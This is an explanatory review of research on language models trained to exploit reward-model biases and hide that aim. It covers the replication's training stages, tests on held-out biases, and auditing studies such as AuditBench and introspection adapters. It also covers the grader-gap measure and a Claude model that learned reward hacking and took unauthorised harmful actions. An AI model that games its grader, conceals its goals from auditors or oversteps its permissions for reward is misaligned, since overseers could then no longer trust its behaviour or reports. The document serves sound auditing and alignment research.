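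To create the preference pairs for the second stage, Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write six answers to each prompt. For four of them, they told it to maximise the reward model's score and to plan how to exploit the biases. A language model then counted how many relevant biases each answer applied, and the researchers used this count as the reward. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest, removed the plans, and dropped any example in which a held-out bias was relevant or applied. They used no real reward model in this stage, so the trained model's behaviour reflects what it had read about reward models rather than training on their scores.

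### Acting on biases known only from documents

The replication tested five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 questions for each bias. The questions were ones where applying the bias would be obviously inappropriate, such as a request for a hummus recipe to test the chocolate bias. After direct preference optimization, the model applied the biases in both groups more often than it had after training only on the documents, so training on the documents alone can't explain the increase. The third stage preserved the increase.

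The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers instead, the model applied the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant but the answer didn't apply it, and imitating those answers would teach the model to leave the bias out. Direct preference optimization learns from the difference between two answers, so an omission in both has little effect. Even if this explanation is right, training on 46 biases does not automatically carry over to others, and five held-out biases are a small sample.

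Another test used biases that appeared in neither the documents nor the training conversations. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models have a certain preference, such as for bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed that preference. Control versions attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Over training, the difference between how often Anthropic's model followed a reward model's preference and how often it followed anyone else's grew by 11 percentage points. The increase was small for the Llama version, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

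### From many habits to one aim

These results are the basis for the claim that the model learned to please reward models in general. The inference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The documents gave the model information about what reward models favour.
2. Later training rewarded many of the behaviours described there, but not the held-out ones.
3. That training made the held-out behaviours more common too.
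4. What the two groups of behaviours have in common is that reward models supposedly favour them.
5. Training therefore probably strengthened a general tendency to do what reward models favour.

A rival explanation is that the model learned each habit separately from the documents. Documents can teach habits as well as facts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of a model called PRISM-4. This training alone made the copies behave as the documents described when prompted as PRISM-4. The replicated reward-model exploiter had probably learned some habits this way too, since supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate at which it applied the held-out biases, so it must already have been applying them.

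The idea that the model learned each bias as a separate habit doesn't explain why the held-out biases became more common when it trained on different ones. Training could have rewarded a held-out bias directly if the filter missed answers that applied it, but the researchers suspect the opposite kind of error, which would have discouraged the held-out biases.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the two groups of behaviours have more in common than reward models' supposed approval. The model read about all of them in the same collection of documents, and many are odd additions to an answer. Training might have taught it to act out whatever those documents describe. The test with news articles is the best way to separate this possibility from a general aim:

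| Observation | Separate habits | Acting out the documents | Pleasing reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out biases become more common when training rewards other biases | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| A newly reported preference has more effect if it belongs to a reward model | Not expected | Not clearly expected | Expected |

The Claude version showed the second effect, which is reasonably good evidence that it has a general aim. The evidence is weaker for Llama, which showed the first effect clearly but the second only slightly.

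Sheshadri and Gupta's group also examined the Llama version with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into "features", only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active wherever the model applied certain biases, including needless decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. It was also active on passages in the training documents that discussed the biases. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text. The shared feature is evidence that the biases are not wholly separate habits, but it could also appear if the model were acting out the documents. The researchers do not report testing whether suppressing the feature would stop the behaviour.

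The model's descriptions of itself are also ambiguous. Before the concealment training, it told a user that its odd habits came from biases in reward models, but it also denied having any explicit rule. It could have been repeating the documents. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later developed a way to make the concealing version say more about itself. They gave many copies of Llama different behaviours and trained one set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its behaviour. They then added the adapter to the replicated model and asked it 100 general questions.

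With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 biases, including one held-out bias, compared with 2 without it. The model never reported trying to maximise a reward model's score. This is weak evidence that it had only separate habits, because the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model and the concealment training had targeted exactly this admission.

### How auditors looked for the aim

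In Anthropic's original exercise, four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. According to VentureBeat, the three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed despite extensive efforts.

The concealment training covered only what the model wrote as the assistant, so auditors could try to get around it by having the model write the user's next message or complete a text that described "the assistant" in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original study, 1.2 per cent of the user messages and 11.4 per cent of the third-person texts revealed information about the biases. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after concealment training. With 100 samples per method, the result for user messages could be chance, since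 a true rate of 1.2 per cent would produce no revealing messages about 30 per cent of the time. The drop for third-person texts is too large to be chance, so the Llama version revealed less about the biases than the original model did under this method.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the model's aim only 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. If runs were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 75 per cent of the time, so the agents probably tended to miss the same things or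 had trouble recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

Success depended mainly on searching the training data and using interpretability tools. Anthropic notes that it had also used this exercise while developing the agent, so the success rates may be unrepresentative. The data search also had an advantage that auditors of an ordinary model would lack, because the training data included documents that described the biases one by one. An aim that arose by accident would leave no such description.

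*AuditBench* extends the design to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from documents and others from example conversations, and all were then trained to conceal it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right.

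Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most effective extra tool raised the rate to 58.0 per cent by having a second language model write many text openings for the target to complete. Most of the gain came from models that had learned from documents, where the rate reached 82.6 per cent even after the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. That training largely removed the gain for models that had learned from conversations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that tools for reading activations helped less than the best prompting tools. The model trained to exploit reward models also learned about their biases from documents, so auditors' success with it may overstate how easily they would detect an aim acquired some other way.

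Shenoy and colleagues report that an agent equipped with their adapter scored 59 per cent on *AuditBench*, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. But 59 per cent is only one point above the 58.0 per cent for text openings.

Auditors may fail on some of the benchmark's models because those models seldom show their hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the models, which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary copy of Qwen3 14B did.

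### Do ordinary models act on beliefs about their graders?

The exercise shows that a language model can have something like a general aim of pleasing reward models, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The researchers invented the biases, taught the model about them and deliberately trained it to pursue them. In the replication, many of the example answers came from a model explicitly told to maximise the reward.

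A model could develop the same aim by accident only if it had beliefs about what its grader favours and training made it act on them. The first condition is easy to meet. Research on length bias and sycophancy is public, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had to word their search so that a language model wouldn't just list biases it had read about.

The best evidence on the second condition comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They use "grader" to mean anything that scores or monitors a model's output, including a reward model. They point out that planting a single belief is not an adequate test. If a model is given documents saying that graders like a certain coding style and then uses that style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader. But it may also have inferred that users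 like the style, or the documents may have made the style more prominent.

Their solution is to train two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader prefers feature f and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers f).

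If the first copy uses f in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the documents only made f more prominent, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed close to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to its beliefs about graders in particular. Late checkpoints might also have learned the contents of documents about graders more readily, which would widen the gap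 without any change in how the model acted on its beliefs.

The effect extended beyond coding style to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing by any means and a developer that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The early checkpoint behaved similarly in both cases, while the late checkpoint's honesty depended strongly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

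The researchers checked their measure on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. On one coding feature, this version's average grader gap was 86 points. Even the unmodified model, which OpenAI had released to the public, had a gap of 33 points. A version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, whose reward hacking was weaker, showed a much smaller change.

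In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large Claude model by reinforcement learning on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. They chose these environments to stand in for a training run whose developers had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking. Unlike the reward-model exploiter, this model was not first given documents about invented biases. It learned to hack the rewards, and in simulated tests it took harmful, unauthorised actions to get a high score, while its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The model it was trained from never attempted unauthorised cyberattacks in these tests.

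Both studies support the idea that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general tendency to pursue whatever a grader rewards. Neither tests whether a model exploits a real concept bias it has read about, for instance by padding its answers because reward models are known to favour length. Højmark and colleagues planted the beliefs they tested, and Qi and colleagues' model could discover by trial and error which hacks earned a reward.

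Detecting such a tendency may be harder than finding the planted one. Qi and colleagues' model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, and they say normal behavioural evaluations would hardly reveal the problem. Written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without stating it, as Højmark and colleagues note.
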